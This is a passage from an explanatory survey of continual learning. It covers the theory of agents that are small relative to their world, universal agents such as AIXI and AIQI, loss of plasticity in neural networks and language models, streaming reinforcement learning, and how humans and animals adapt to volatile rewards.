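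In a small experiment, the agent sees one of three signals, then a series of blanks, and must finally name the signal. With two internal states, the global search reached a total reward of 0.474, the same as an exhaustive search, while the small-step search got stuck at 0.191. Reward rose with the number of internal states up to three, then stopped rising. The distinctions that affect an agent's reward therefore determine how much memory it needs, and these may be few even in a huge environment.

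These results don't provide a design for agents in a changing world. Velicheti and colleagues assume a stationary environment and exploratory data that are collected once. Their search also tests each candidate in repeated episodes, which an agent with a single life can't do. The agent's rule and policy are fixed once the search ends, so the theory describes how a small agent can converge well.

### An agent inside the computer that runs its world

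An explicit limit in bits is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases. It also rules out making the agent larger, which has driven much of the progress in machine learning. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a setting where an agent of any size is too small.

Their environment is a *universal* computer, which can run any program, with unlimited memory. It is also *local*, because each memory cell changes according to the same rule and depends only on nearby cells. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white squares. Each square's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours, and people have built working computers out of patterns in the grid. An agent in such a world is a finite patch of cells. Some cells receive input, some hold the agent's internal state and some produce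 output, and the same rule that updates the rest of the world carries out the agent's calculations.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is equivalent to an ordinary agent in a partially observable environment with infinitely many states. The embedded agent's patch is finite, so there is always behaviour it can't produce. For example, an agent with three bits of internal state has only eight configurations, so with a constant input it must return to an earlier one within eight steps and then repeat itself.

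They propose that such an agent should maximise *interactivity*. The definition uses algorithmic complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence. Interactivity is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus its complexity for someone who already knows the past:

I = K(future) − K(future | past).

Here behaviour includes the agent's inputs as well as its outputs. For the next 1,000 bits of behaviour, the rough values are:

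| Future behaviour | K(future) | K(future \| past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| New coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | near 0 |
| An exact repeat of 1,000 earlier coin tosses | 1,000 | near 0 | 1,000 |

High interactivity thus requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. The first main theorem bounds the greatest possible interactivity of an agent of capacity C between αC and C, apart from constants, with α somewhere between 0 and 1. The upper bound holds because a sequence can't be more complex than the machine that generates it. The proof of the lower bound constructs an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search for the best continuation. A finite agent could therefore always achieve more interactivity with more capacity.

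The argument for the upper bound assumes that the agent generates the whole sequence. This is correct if the agent observes only its own actions. If the environment supplies the inputs, they may be more complex than anything the agent could generate, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

By the second theorem, an agent that maximises a computable version of interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. In the proof for a finite machine, "stops learning" means that the internal state no longer changes at all. By that standard, a device that endlessly replays a stored random tune is still learning, and it also scores well on the original definition of interactivity (last row of the table). Lewandowski and colleagues present the link between interactivity and adaptability as a speculative thesis, and the replaying device is a reason to doubt it.

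The computable version is harder to satisfy in this way. Algorithmic complexity can't be calculated in general, so this version uses prediction error instead. A predictor forecasts the agent's future behaviour, and the score is the sum over all steps of the difference in squared error between a frozen copy of the predictor and a copy that keeps learning. Behaviour scores well only if it is new to the predictor but learnable. The score is zero if the behaviour is a loop the predictor has already learned, because neither copy makes errors, and about zero if the behaviour is noise, because both copies do equally badly.

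In the experiment, the agent has no outside world and observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A policy network turns each action into the next, and a linear predictor forecasts future actions. The agent simulates the next ten steps, including how the predictor would learn over them, and adjusts the policy to raise the score. Some policies were standard ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero between layers. Others were *deep linear* networks, which have several layers but skip this step, so they can compute only what a single matrix can.

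The deep linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, which a linear rule can predict for a short time but not for long. The ReLU networks collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider helped a little, and making them deeper helped a lot. Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse with loss of plasticity, a trained network's declining ability to learn new things. They also suggest a more mundane explanation for part of the difference. Looking ten steps ahead through a four-layer network is like training a 40-layer network, which is often unstable. The linear predictor may also have contributed, since it suits a policy whose output follows a linear pattern.

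This task gives limited support to the claim that agents in the real world must never stop learning. The score is defined as the benefit of continued learning, so a predictor that has stopped learning scores zero, whatever its size. The experiment therefore shows that it is possible to construct tasks that require continued learning, and that a common kind of network fails at one of them. The task has no outside reward, such as food or money, and nobody has yet shown that agents with high interactivity collect more of any such reward. The proposal also still relies on maximisation, since the agent uses reinforcement learning to make a single number as large as possible.

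### AIXI and AIQI: universal agents with unlimited computation

At the opposite extreme is *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment at once. It gives each environment ν a prior weight w(ν), which is larger for environments that a shorter program can describe, and combines their predictions into a mixture:

ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ w(ν) ν(observations and rewards | actions).

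It then takes the action with the highest expected return according to ξ. Each new observation shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it.

Many changing environments pose no special difficulty for AIXI. Suppose the left button gives a reward for the first 1,000 presses and the right button does from then on. The program "left always gives a reward" is about ten bits shorter than "left gives a reward until press 1,000, then right does", because the second has to contain the number 1,000. The second program's prior weight is therefore about a thousandth as large. Both programs predict the first 1,000 rewards perfectly, so the odds stay at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the first. One unrewarded press then reduces the first program's probability to zero, and the second is among the simplest that remain. AIXI needs no restarts or sliding window because it treats a change in the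 rules as part of a fixed program, which is the full version of the enlarged-state defence of the optimal policy.

AIXI can stop exploring too early. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent eventually stays within a small margin of the best possible value in every computable environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that avoids this problem by occasionally acting at random. AIQI has no model of the environment and does not plan. As in Q-learning, it predicts the return from each action, but it makes these predictions by weighing a class of possible predictors against its entire history.

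Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected return eventually comes within any chosen margin ε of the best possible return and stays there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the return is scaled to the same range. For a margin of 0.1 and a γ of 0.9, their conditions allow one random choice in every 1,000 steps and require AIQI to predict returns over at least 66 steps. The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes. The best possible return is also defined as the best available from the agent's current situation, however it got there. An agent that keeps making occasional random choices will sooner or later fall into any trap that is always one wrong action away, and it still counts as optimal under the theorem afterwards. Deviation regret similarly doesn't penalise an agent for a single irreversible mistake.

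The universal agents show that maximising reward is a coherent goal in any computable world, including one that keeps changing, but not that an agent of limited size can pursue it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that AIXI's environments are computable but AIXI itself is not, so the agent is computationally more powerful than its world. *Embedded World-Models* (MIRI, 2018) adds that an agent which is part of its environment would need an exact model of itself to model that environment exactly, and the self-model would have to be as big as the agent. An AIXI that met another AIXI would also be outside the environments it can consider, because the other AIXI is not computable.

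AIQI has a version of the same problem. Its class of predictors must include the correct one, but the correct one depends on AIQI's own future behaviour, which depends on the class. Theorists can satisfy this condition with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. Kim and Lee write that researchers in universal AI assume a perfect Bayesian learner so that they can set aside the difficulties of continual learning, such as forgetting, and study which objective such a learner should have. The big world hypothesis is about what to do without a perfect learner, so AIXI and AIQI do not help answer that question.

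### Whether larger models will close the gap

Tracking helps an agent less as its memory grows. In the building with 1,000 levers, an agent that permanently stores 900 of the answers and guesses the rest is right 95 per cent of the time. If it keeps one of those 900 bits free to track the current room's answer, its accuracy rises to 99.95 per cent. Tracking therefore adds about 5 percentage points to this agent's accuracy, compared with almost 50 for the one-bit agent and none for an agent with 1,000 bits.

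*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the more optimistic *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues (2024), which says that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, an agent trained in a learned simulation of the world might work in the real one without further learning. If the world remains too big to simulate fully, the agent will need partial models, which predict only some of what happens, and will have to decide continually what to keep in them.

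Convergence between networks is weaker evidence than it may seem, because networks could share a good general model of the world and still lack the details on which a particular agent's reward depends. Other agents also impose a limit that more hardware can't remove. An agent that contains an exact model of another agent, plus anything else, must be the larger of the two, so two agents can't both model each other exactly. As machines grow, the world each one faces also grows, because it includes the other machines.

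However, the size of the world doesn't determine how much an agent loses. A thermostat is vastly smaller than the atmosphere but still works, because it needs little information beyond one temperature reading. Continued learning helps only if the details that the agent can't store affect its reward and its recent experience helps it to fill them in. Both conditions vary from task to task. One could test them by training agents of increasing size on the same task and measuring how much reward each one loses when its learning is switched off. If that loss shrank towards zero as the agents grew, the result would favour larger models. The interactivity experiments can't test this, because their task becomes harder as the agent grows.

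## Training experiments: neural networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent that has good reason to keep learning may still be unable to. A standard neural network trained on a long sequence of tasks usually learns the later ones worse than the earlier ones. This *loss of plasticity* may partly explain why the ReLU networks collapsed in the interactivity experiments, but it also occurs in ordinary tasks with ordinary rewards.

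A neural network consists of layers of *units*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights start as small random numbers. *Backpropagation* calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

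*Catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old skills, is a different problem from losing the ability to learn. A network keeps everything it has learned in one set of weights, so changing them to suit a new task can damage what it needs for an old one, as Zuffer, Burke and Harandi explain in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes this as a conflict of gradients, in which the step that reduces the error on the new task increases it on the old one.

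*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a common measure of forgetting, which is the score on a task just after training on it minus the score on that task at the end of the whole sequence. Suppose a network trains on ten equally hard tasks. If it scores 90 per cent on the first task right after learning it but only 40 per cent at the end, it has forgotten 50 points. If it scores 70 per cent on the tenth task after the same amount of training, it has also lost 20 points of plasticity, though either loss can occur without the other.

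The early remedy for forgetting was *replay*, which mixes stored examples of old tasks with examples of new ones, but the store keeps growing. Kumar and colleagues showed that forgetting can be the best use of a small memory. Loss of plasticity is harder to justify this way, because a network of the same size with fresh random weights would learn the new task better.

### Picture pairs, growing classes and a walking ant

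Psychologists noticed this loss of learning ability around 2000. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, gave the fullest demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They drew pairs from 1,000 kinds of object in the image collection ImageNet, which gives about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 small training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so any fall in accuracy had to come from the network.

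The networks scored up to 88 per cent on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little or no better than a linear network, which has no intermediate layers. Some learning rates delayed the decline, but none that the team tried prevented it.

A second experiment used a larger network and CIFAR-100, a collection of images of 100 kinds of object. The network began with five kinds and received five more at a time. All the earlier images remained available, so the experiment mainly tested plasticity rather than forgetting. At every stage, Dohare and colleagues compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same images. The earlier training helped up to 40 kinds, but then did increasing harm. With all 100 kinds, the original network was 5 per cent less accurate than the one trained from scratch, despite having made 20 times as many passes through its training images.

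The third experiment is the most relevant to agents. A simulated four-legged "ant" earned reward for moving forwards, and every 2 million steps the friction of the floor changed to a random value between 0.02 and 2. The agent learned with PPO, the method that also failed on the simulated swimming robot. It walked well until the first change, then did worse and worse.

PPO also failed when the friction stayed the same. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Experimenters typically stop at 3 million steps, just before the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute it to the agent forgetting a good way of walking and then being unable to learn one again. A reinforcement learner's data changes even in a stationary environment, because each change in its policy leads it into different situations.

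### What goes wrong inside the network

To look for causes, Dohare and colleagues used a problem that required less computation, a sequence of 800 tasks in which a network recognises handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. Three changes occurred as the network lost plasticity.

First, some units died. If a ReLU unit's weighted sum is negative for every image, its output is always zero. Small changes to its weights then do not affect the error, so gradient descent does not change them and the unit stays dead. At one learning rate, up to a quarter of the units died.

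The weights also grew, which tends to slow gradient descent. Finally, the units became less varied. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's output varies. If four directions each account for a quarter of the output, the effective rank is 4. If one accounts for 97 per cent and the other three for 1 per cent each, it is about 1.2, so most of the layer is redundant.

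*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) explains why training doesn't repair such a network. Suppose two units have identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights. Backpropagation calculates the same correction for both, on this and every later task, so they remain copies and the network effectively has one unit fewer. Joudaki and colleagues prove that gradient descent can't escape from states with such *cloned* units or with permanently inactive ones. The theorem requires only certain sums of the weights to be identical, not the individual weights.

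Joudaki and colleagues enlarged trained networks by copying units, and ordinary training never made use of the extra units. In simple networks, a single step with noise 1 per cent as large as the gradient was enough to start separating the copies. The researchers had made these copies exact, but ordinary training more often produces near-copies, which the theorem doesn't cover. They also point out that networks that compress what they learn into a few dimensions tend to generalise better on the current task, but the same compression pushes them towards the trap.

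These findings don't fully explain why networks lose plasticity. *Dropout*, which switches off random units during training, separated the clones in these experiments, but on the scrambled digits it increased the loss of plasticity without worsening any of the three signs. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause is still unknown.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues reasoned that a new network learns well because its weights are small, random and varied, and that ordinary training uses up this variety without replacing it. Their algorithm, *continual backpropagation*, keeps adding more. After each ordinary training step, it does the following in every layer:

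1. It scores each unit's usefulness. The score is a running average of the size of the unit's output times the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 1 and −3 contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2. With outgoing weights of 0.1 and −0.1, it would contribute only 0.1.
2. It sets aside units that are too young to judge, for example those less than 1,000 steps old.
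3. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of remaining units to a counter. In the CIFAR-100 experiment the fraction was one in 100,000, so for a layer of 512 units the counter reached 1 about every 200 steps.
4. When the counter reaches 1, it replaces the least useful unit. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

The zero outgoing weights keep a new unit from disturbing what the network already does. They also give the unit a score of zero, so it needs protection at first.

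Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. On the image pairs, a network trained with it ended up slightly more accurate than a new network. On the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the images, while a new network needed about 125. For the ant, the team combined continual backpropagation with a mild penalty on large weights. The agent then coped with the changes in friction, and when friction was constant it kept improving until the end of the 50 million steps.

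In the constant-friction experiment, every algorithm had the same physics and the same reward, and PPO learned to walk reasonably well before it collapsed. Changing how the network updates its weights was enough to prevent the collapse. The fault was therefore in the training method, so the experiment is not evidence against maximising reward. It does weaken the assumption that a method that learns one task well can go on to learn many more.

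The algorithm scores units using only the current data, so it may discard one that was needed for an earlier task, and it does nothing to prevent forgetting. With PPO, the results were sensitive to the replacement rate. The team also chose the settings for the image pairs by average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks, a kind of lifetime tuning that Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues criticise.

### Other remedies

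*L2 regularisation* penalises large weights, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. A network with plain L2 regularisation kept improving on the image pairs for at least 5,000 tasks. On the scrambled digits, the penalty only slowed the decline. For the ant, it prevented a collapse only when it was so strong that the agent ended up with a mediocre way of walking. *Shrink and Perturb* combines the penalty with random noise in all the weights. It almost solved the problem on the digits but helped the ant little more than L2 regularisation did. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting plasticity requires a random component, but their image-pair result with L2 regularisation alone makes this less clear-cut.

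*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes pulling each weight towards its own starting value instead of zero. Its method, L2 Init, minimises

error + λ × (sum of squared differences between current and initial weights),

where λ sets the strength of the pull. If a weight started at 0.3 and the current task doesn't need it, it drifts back to 0.3, ready for another use. The effect is a gradual reset of the least useful weights, and the paper reports much less loss of plasticity than with ordinary L2 regularisation.

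But the starting values contain no information about the problem, so there is little reason to return the weights to those exact numbers. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant that compares only the overall distributions of the current and starting weights. Unlike L2 Init, the variant doesn't penalise two weights in a layer for exchanging their starting values.

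The evidence on normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, is mixed. Dohare and colleagues tested a version that rescales each unit using its outputs on past examples. It helped at first, but performance later fell more sharply than with plain backpropagation. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the units of a layer relative to one another on a single example, has done better in several experiments with robots.

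The most drastic remedy is to reset the whole network from time to time, much as restarting algorithms in learning theory discard their estimates. This can work if the agent has stored a large amount of past experience that the new network can learn from quickly. Without that stored experience, the agent loses everything it knew. *AltNet* describes a compromise in which the agent keeps several networks and resets one at a time.

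Part of the problem comes from *Adam*, the usual algorithm for setting the size of each step. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. With the standard settings, the first average responds to new gradients a hundred times faster than the second. If gradients have long been about 1 and one of 100 arrives, the next step is 3.3 times the normal size. If both averages instead keep 99 per cent of their old value at each update, the step shrinks to a fifth of the normal size. This change made PPO's failure on the ant less severe but did not prevent it.

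### Gradual change and large language models

Most of these experiments switch tasks abruptly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended each task into the next and found that this substantially reduced the loss of plasticity. They argue that a network at a good solution can follow it if it moves a little at a time, whereas a sudden change may leave the network stuck at a poor one. They suggest that standard tests exaggerate the problem because real change is rarely abrupt. For instance, when the meaning of a word shifts, the old and new senses coexist for a time.

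Networks can lose plasticity without abrupt change, as the ant's network did on a floor that never changed. The best evidence outside reinforcement learning comes from *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on eight languages in turn. The models had 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary). They trained on each language for 5 billion tokens, or pieces of words, before moving to the next, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a language outside the cycle, and measured how quickly it learned.

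At first, experience with other languages helped the larger models to learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got slower at it. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted a formula for the number of turns before the decline begins in a model with P parameters:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83.

Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that the decline begins after 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with seven billion. Developers already train models for longer than that. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. But the formula is based on models less than a twentieth the size of Llama-3-8B, and it predicts when learning starts to slow,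 not when it becomes impossible. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small.

The same decline appeared in three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, although it developed more slowly in the largest. Inactive units and growing weights, the usual signs of the problem, did not explain it. In a model with 53 million parameters, over 95 per cent of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. A model with 12 million parameters lost more plasticity, yet its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. In a third model, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning got worse.

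Longer initial training can also make a language model harder to *fine-tune*, which means adapting a general model to a purpose through a shorter period of training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, from different points in its initial training. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion version before fine-tuning but over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests afterwards. A seven-billion-parameter model showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens. Both findings fit the formula, although the measurements are not equivalent. The researchers found that the same random disturbance to the weights does more damage the longer a model has trained, so much of what they observed is forgetting during fine-tuning.

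Stronger *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, may help language models stay able to learn. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with different strengths of weight decay in models with up to 4 billion parameters. The customary value is 0.1. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a value of 1 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest error before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best results after it. Developers who choose the value that gives the lowest error before fine-tuning may therefore end up with a less adaptable model. At present this mainly affects the few rounds of training before release, because most language models' weights are fixed after that.

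### Learning from each experience once

Deep reinforcement learning usually works from stored experience. PPO collects a batch of perhaps 2,000 steps before each update, and another popular method, *soft actor-critic* (SAC), draws on the last million steps. After the environment changes, much of this experience is out of date. A *streaming* agent uses each step once, as it arrives, and then discards it. The original Q-learning algorithm worked this way, but streaming has been notoriously unstable with deep networks.

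Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, measured how unstable. On 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks, they reduced the store of standard methods to a single step. Typical performance fell almost to the level of random actions, even with the best of 30 settings for each task. Their own recipe, Stream-X, rescales observations and rewards, uses layer normalisation, begins with few connections and limits the size of every update. For each weight, it divides the proposed change u by a ceiling v:

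v = max(βv, |u|), change in weight = α u/v,

where α is the learning rate and β, slightly below 1, lets the ceiling sink slowly. No weight can then move by more than α in one step. Suppose β is 0.9 and the proposed changes are 1, 100 and 1. The ceiling goes from 1 to 100 to 90, and the weight moves by α, α and α/90. A single freak observation can't wreck the network, but the agent learns less from the next few.

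With one fixed group of settings per algorithm, Stream-X often did about as well as the methods with large stores. Elsayed and colleagues then tested it on the simulated ant, switching the floor between high and very low friction every 2 million steps. The streaming agent recovered after every change and did at least as well on each type of floor as it had the previous time. SAC learned to walk at the first friction level, but its performance collapsed at the first change and never recovered. PPO avoided a collapse but did not show the same steady recovery. Old experience in the store can explain SAC's initial trouble, but not why it kept failing after the store had filled with new experience. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether the streaming agent did better because it stored nothing or because of its other ingredients.

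They also ran the method on real hardware. A small walking robot learned over 11 hours to turn towards a given direction, in a laboratory where people moved about and the daylight changed. It still got a fresh start every two minutes, so it did not learn without interruption. Another version, running on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, learned the video game Pong from the screen image, and its share of wins rose from 45 to 97 per cent.

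### Adapting to sudden change

Several researchers have tested how fast a trained agent adapts to changed conditions. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal. After a further period under familiar conditions, they disabled one leg, moved the goals to one side or made the floor slippery. The robot then had 1.5 million steps to adapt. The table gives its best success rate during those steps, with the average in brackets.

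| Method | Disabled leg | Moved goals | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO | 41% (11%) | 6% (1%) | 0% (0%) |
| Streaming with limited updates | 97% (75%) | 66% (18%) | 37% (10%) |
| The same with continual backpropagation | 92% (70%) | 60% (25%) | 34% (15%) |
| The same with layer normalisation | 86% (54%) | 85% (44%) | 68% (28%) |

Streaming clearly did better than PPO, and no remedy for loss of plasticity was consistently best. The averages are a fairer measure than the best of about 150 tests, which overstates how well an unstable learner performs. The averages also show how slow adaptation was. At 20 actions a second, 1.5 million steps would take about 21 hours, and a robot on the slippery floor would have failed most of the time during that period.

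Other robots did worse. With layer normalisation, an arm that had to push a cube to a new place reached a success rate of 78 per cent, which then fell to around 20 per cent. A humanoid with impaired joints moved a box in at most 25 per cent of attempts, compared with 8 per cent without further learning. Each robot faced only one change, so these experiments provide little evidence about plasticity over a lifetime.

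Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, compared different kinds of agent in small grid worlds. In one, the key that opened a door changed without warning from yellow to blue. Dreamer, which learns a neural model of its world and trains inside it, adapted fastest. Balloch's own agent, WorldCloner, came second. It learns explicit rules about what each action does and rewrites them when a prediction fails. PPO, which has no model of the world, was the slowest.

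The agents ranked differently when the change made the task easier. In another environment, deadly lava blocked the shortest path to the goal, and then the lava became harmless. WorldCloner found the shortcut sooner than PPO, and Dreamer never found it. In a separate comparison of eleven exploration methods, some agents found the shortcut and others kept taking the longer route. As with adaptive restarts, the improvement did not show up in the reward of an agent that kept avoiding the lava, so that agent had nothing new to learn from, however plastic its network.

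## Animals and simulated organisms: behaviour without a fixed reward

Animals learn throughout a single life, without resets or a designer to score their actions. Researchers have studied how animals cope with change and what, if anything, they maximise.

### Learning faster when outcomes are volatile

Psychologists often use an update like that of Q-learning to model how people and animals estimate a probability. Suppose the chance of a reward is 0.8 and then falls to 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.05, the estimate takes about 14 trials on average to drop below 0.5, but with a rate of 0.25 it takes only 3. The higher rate also makes the estimate noisier. While the chance stays at 0.8, the estimate typically strays from it by 0.15 at the higher rate and by 0.06 at the lower one. A good learner should therefore raise its learning rate when the environment becomes *volatile*, meaning that the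 probabilities in it change often.

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people adjust their learning rate to how quickly their environment changes. Eighteen volunteers chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 per cent of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80 per cent of the time, but the favoured colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the volunteers went through the volatile phase first. Whatever the order, their learning rates were higher in the volatile phase. In both phases the rates were close to those of a Bayesian learner that estimates the current probability, how fast it is changing, and how likely that speed is to change.

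The Bayesian learner predicted 87 per cent of the volunteers' choices, although Behrens and colleagues had not fitted its learning to them. The margin was small, as a model with a fitted learning rate for each person predicted 85 per cent and one with a separate rate for each phase predicted 86 per cent. The Bayesian learner is also a single fixed rule with a varying learning rate, so the result is compatible with an optimal policy over histories.

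Later experiments have had mixed results on whether people learn faster in volatile environments. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, participants switched at random between a stable and a volatile "casino" and learned faster in the volatile one, and a second experiment with 51 people replicated this. Lloyd, McKay and Furl (2025), in *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, found the opposite. Their 181 participants picked apples from trees that yielded less each time, and had to decide when to spend six seconds moving to a new tree. In the volatile orchard, the richness of new trees and how quickly they ran out changed every 30 choices. Simulations showed that a higher learning rate would be best there, but people's learning rates were lower. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that some randomness in people's choices helped them cope instead.

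### Matching choices to payoffs

People can do badly even in an environment that never changes. Suppose one button gives a reward on 70 per cent of trials and another on the remaining 30 per cent. Always pressing the better button wins 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead press it on about 70 per cent of trials, a pattern called *probability matching*, and win only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time.

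*Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes probability matching to people's continued exploration and the extra weight they give to recent outcomes. Both habits make sense in a changing world. The best policy on the two-button machine whose rewards sometimes swapped was to press whichever button last gave a reward. Someone who follows that rule on the 70–30 problem presses the better button exactly 70 per cent of the time.

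Another explanation for probability matching is that people look for a pattern in a random sequence. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) compared humans and Guinea baboons on closely matched tasks. The humans were paid for correct choices over 240 trials. With two options, they either probability matched or came somewhat closer to the best policy. With three options, where patterns are harder to look for, they came closer still. The baboons maximised with both two and three options, but when the researchers let them correct a wrong choice and still get the food, they began to choose at random or favour one position on the screen. These results support the pattern explanation, although other experiments have found matching even when people saw only totals, with no sequence to search.

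Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo proposed an evolutionary explanation. In one example, birds nest either in a valley or on a hill. Only the valley nests succeed in 70 per cent of seasons, and only the hill nests succeed in the rest. Each successful bird leaves three offspring. If every bird picks the valley, the first bad season wipes out the population. If 70 per cent pick it, the population typically grows by a factor of 3 × 0.7^0.7 × 0.3^0.3 = 1.63 per season, and no other split does better. The reasoning is the same as for the gambler whose gains and losses multiply, and it requires nests in the same place to succeed or fail together. If each nest succeeded or failed independently, a population that always chose the valley would grow by a factor of 2.1 per season, compared with 1.74 for one that split 70/30.

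*To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) found probability matching in a game played for real money. The amount of randomness in people's choices varied with the payoffs, as evolutionary models predict. Saldana and colleagues object that the evolutionary theory doesn't explain why young children and other primates tend to maximise.

Another kind of matching is a good strategy even for a lone individual. In many animal experiments, a reward that becomes available stays there until the animal collects it. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* points out that the animal then does better if it occasionally visits the poorer option. Suppose that on each trial a new reward appears with probability 0.3 at option A and 0.05 at option B, provided the option is empty. Always choosing A earns 0.3 rewards per trial. After ten trials without a visit, B holds a reward with probability 1 −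 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. An animal that chooses at random, picking A 89 per cent of the time, earns 0.325 rewards per trial, the most that any fixed random mixture can earn. Option A then receives 89 per cent of the choices and supplies 89 per cent of the rewards. This equality is the *matching law*, which researchers have observed in pigeons, rats, monkeys and humans.

Animals often choose more evenly than the matching law predicts, and psychologists have usually attributed this *undermatching* to error. Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues studied two monkeys in a task of this kind, where the relative payoffs changed without warning about every 100 trials (*Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*, 2019). The monkeys collected a larger share of the available rewards in sessions with more undermatching.

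Iigaya and colleagues attribute this to a mixture of fast and slow learning. Suppose one target supplies 80 per cent of the rewards now and 50 per cent in the long run. A fast average is unbiased but typically off by 0.2, while a slow average stays at 0.5. Giving the slow average 30 per cent of the weight shifts the estimate by 0.09 towards an even split, but reduces the typical error from 0.20 to 0.17. The monkeys' choices fit the prediction that more undermatching goes with longer memory. This gives the account some support beyond explaining undermatching after the fact, but the evidence is still a correlation in two animals.

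### Where an animal's reward comes from

In these experiments the researcher decides what counts as a reward. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) argue that in nature nothing outside an animal gives it a reward signal. The animal senses the taste of an apple as it senses anything else, and has to work out for itself what the taste is worth. They call this the *reward paradox*. A fixed value for each taste, built in by evolution, would not be enough, because a hamburger is worth less to someone who has just eaten, is nervous before an exam or is a vegetarian.

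They propose that animals compare their current internal state with a desired one, the *set point*, and that humans also learn set points for things like money and status. As evidence, they cite taxi drivers who go home after earning a certain amount, even on days with plenty of customers.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already given a mathematical version for bodily needs. They define an animal's *drive* as the distance between its internal state and the set point:

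D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the level of a bodily variable such as glucose or temperature, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m set the shape of the function. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose energy is the only variable, its set point is 20, and a meal adds 4 units. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the deviation from the set point.

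| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
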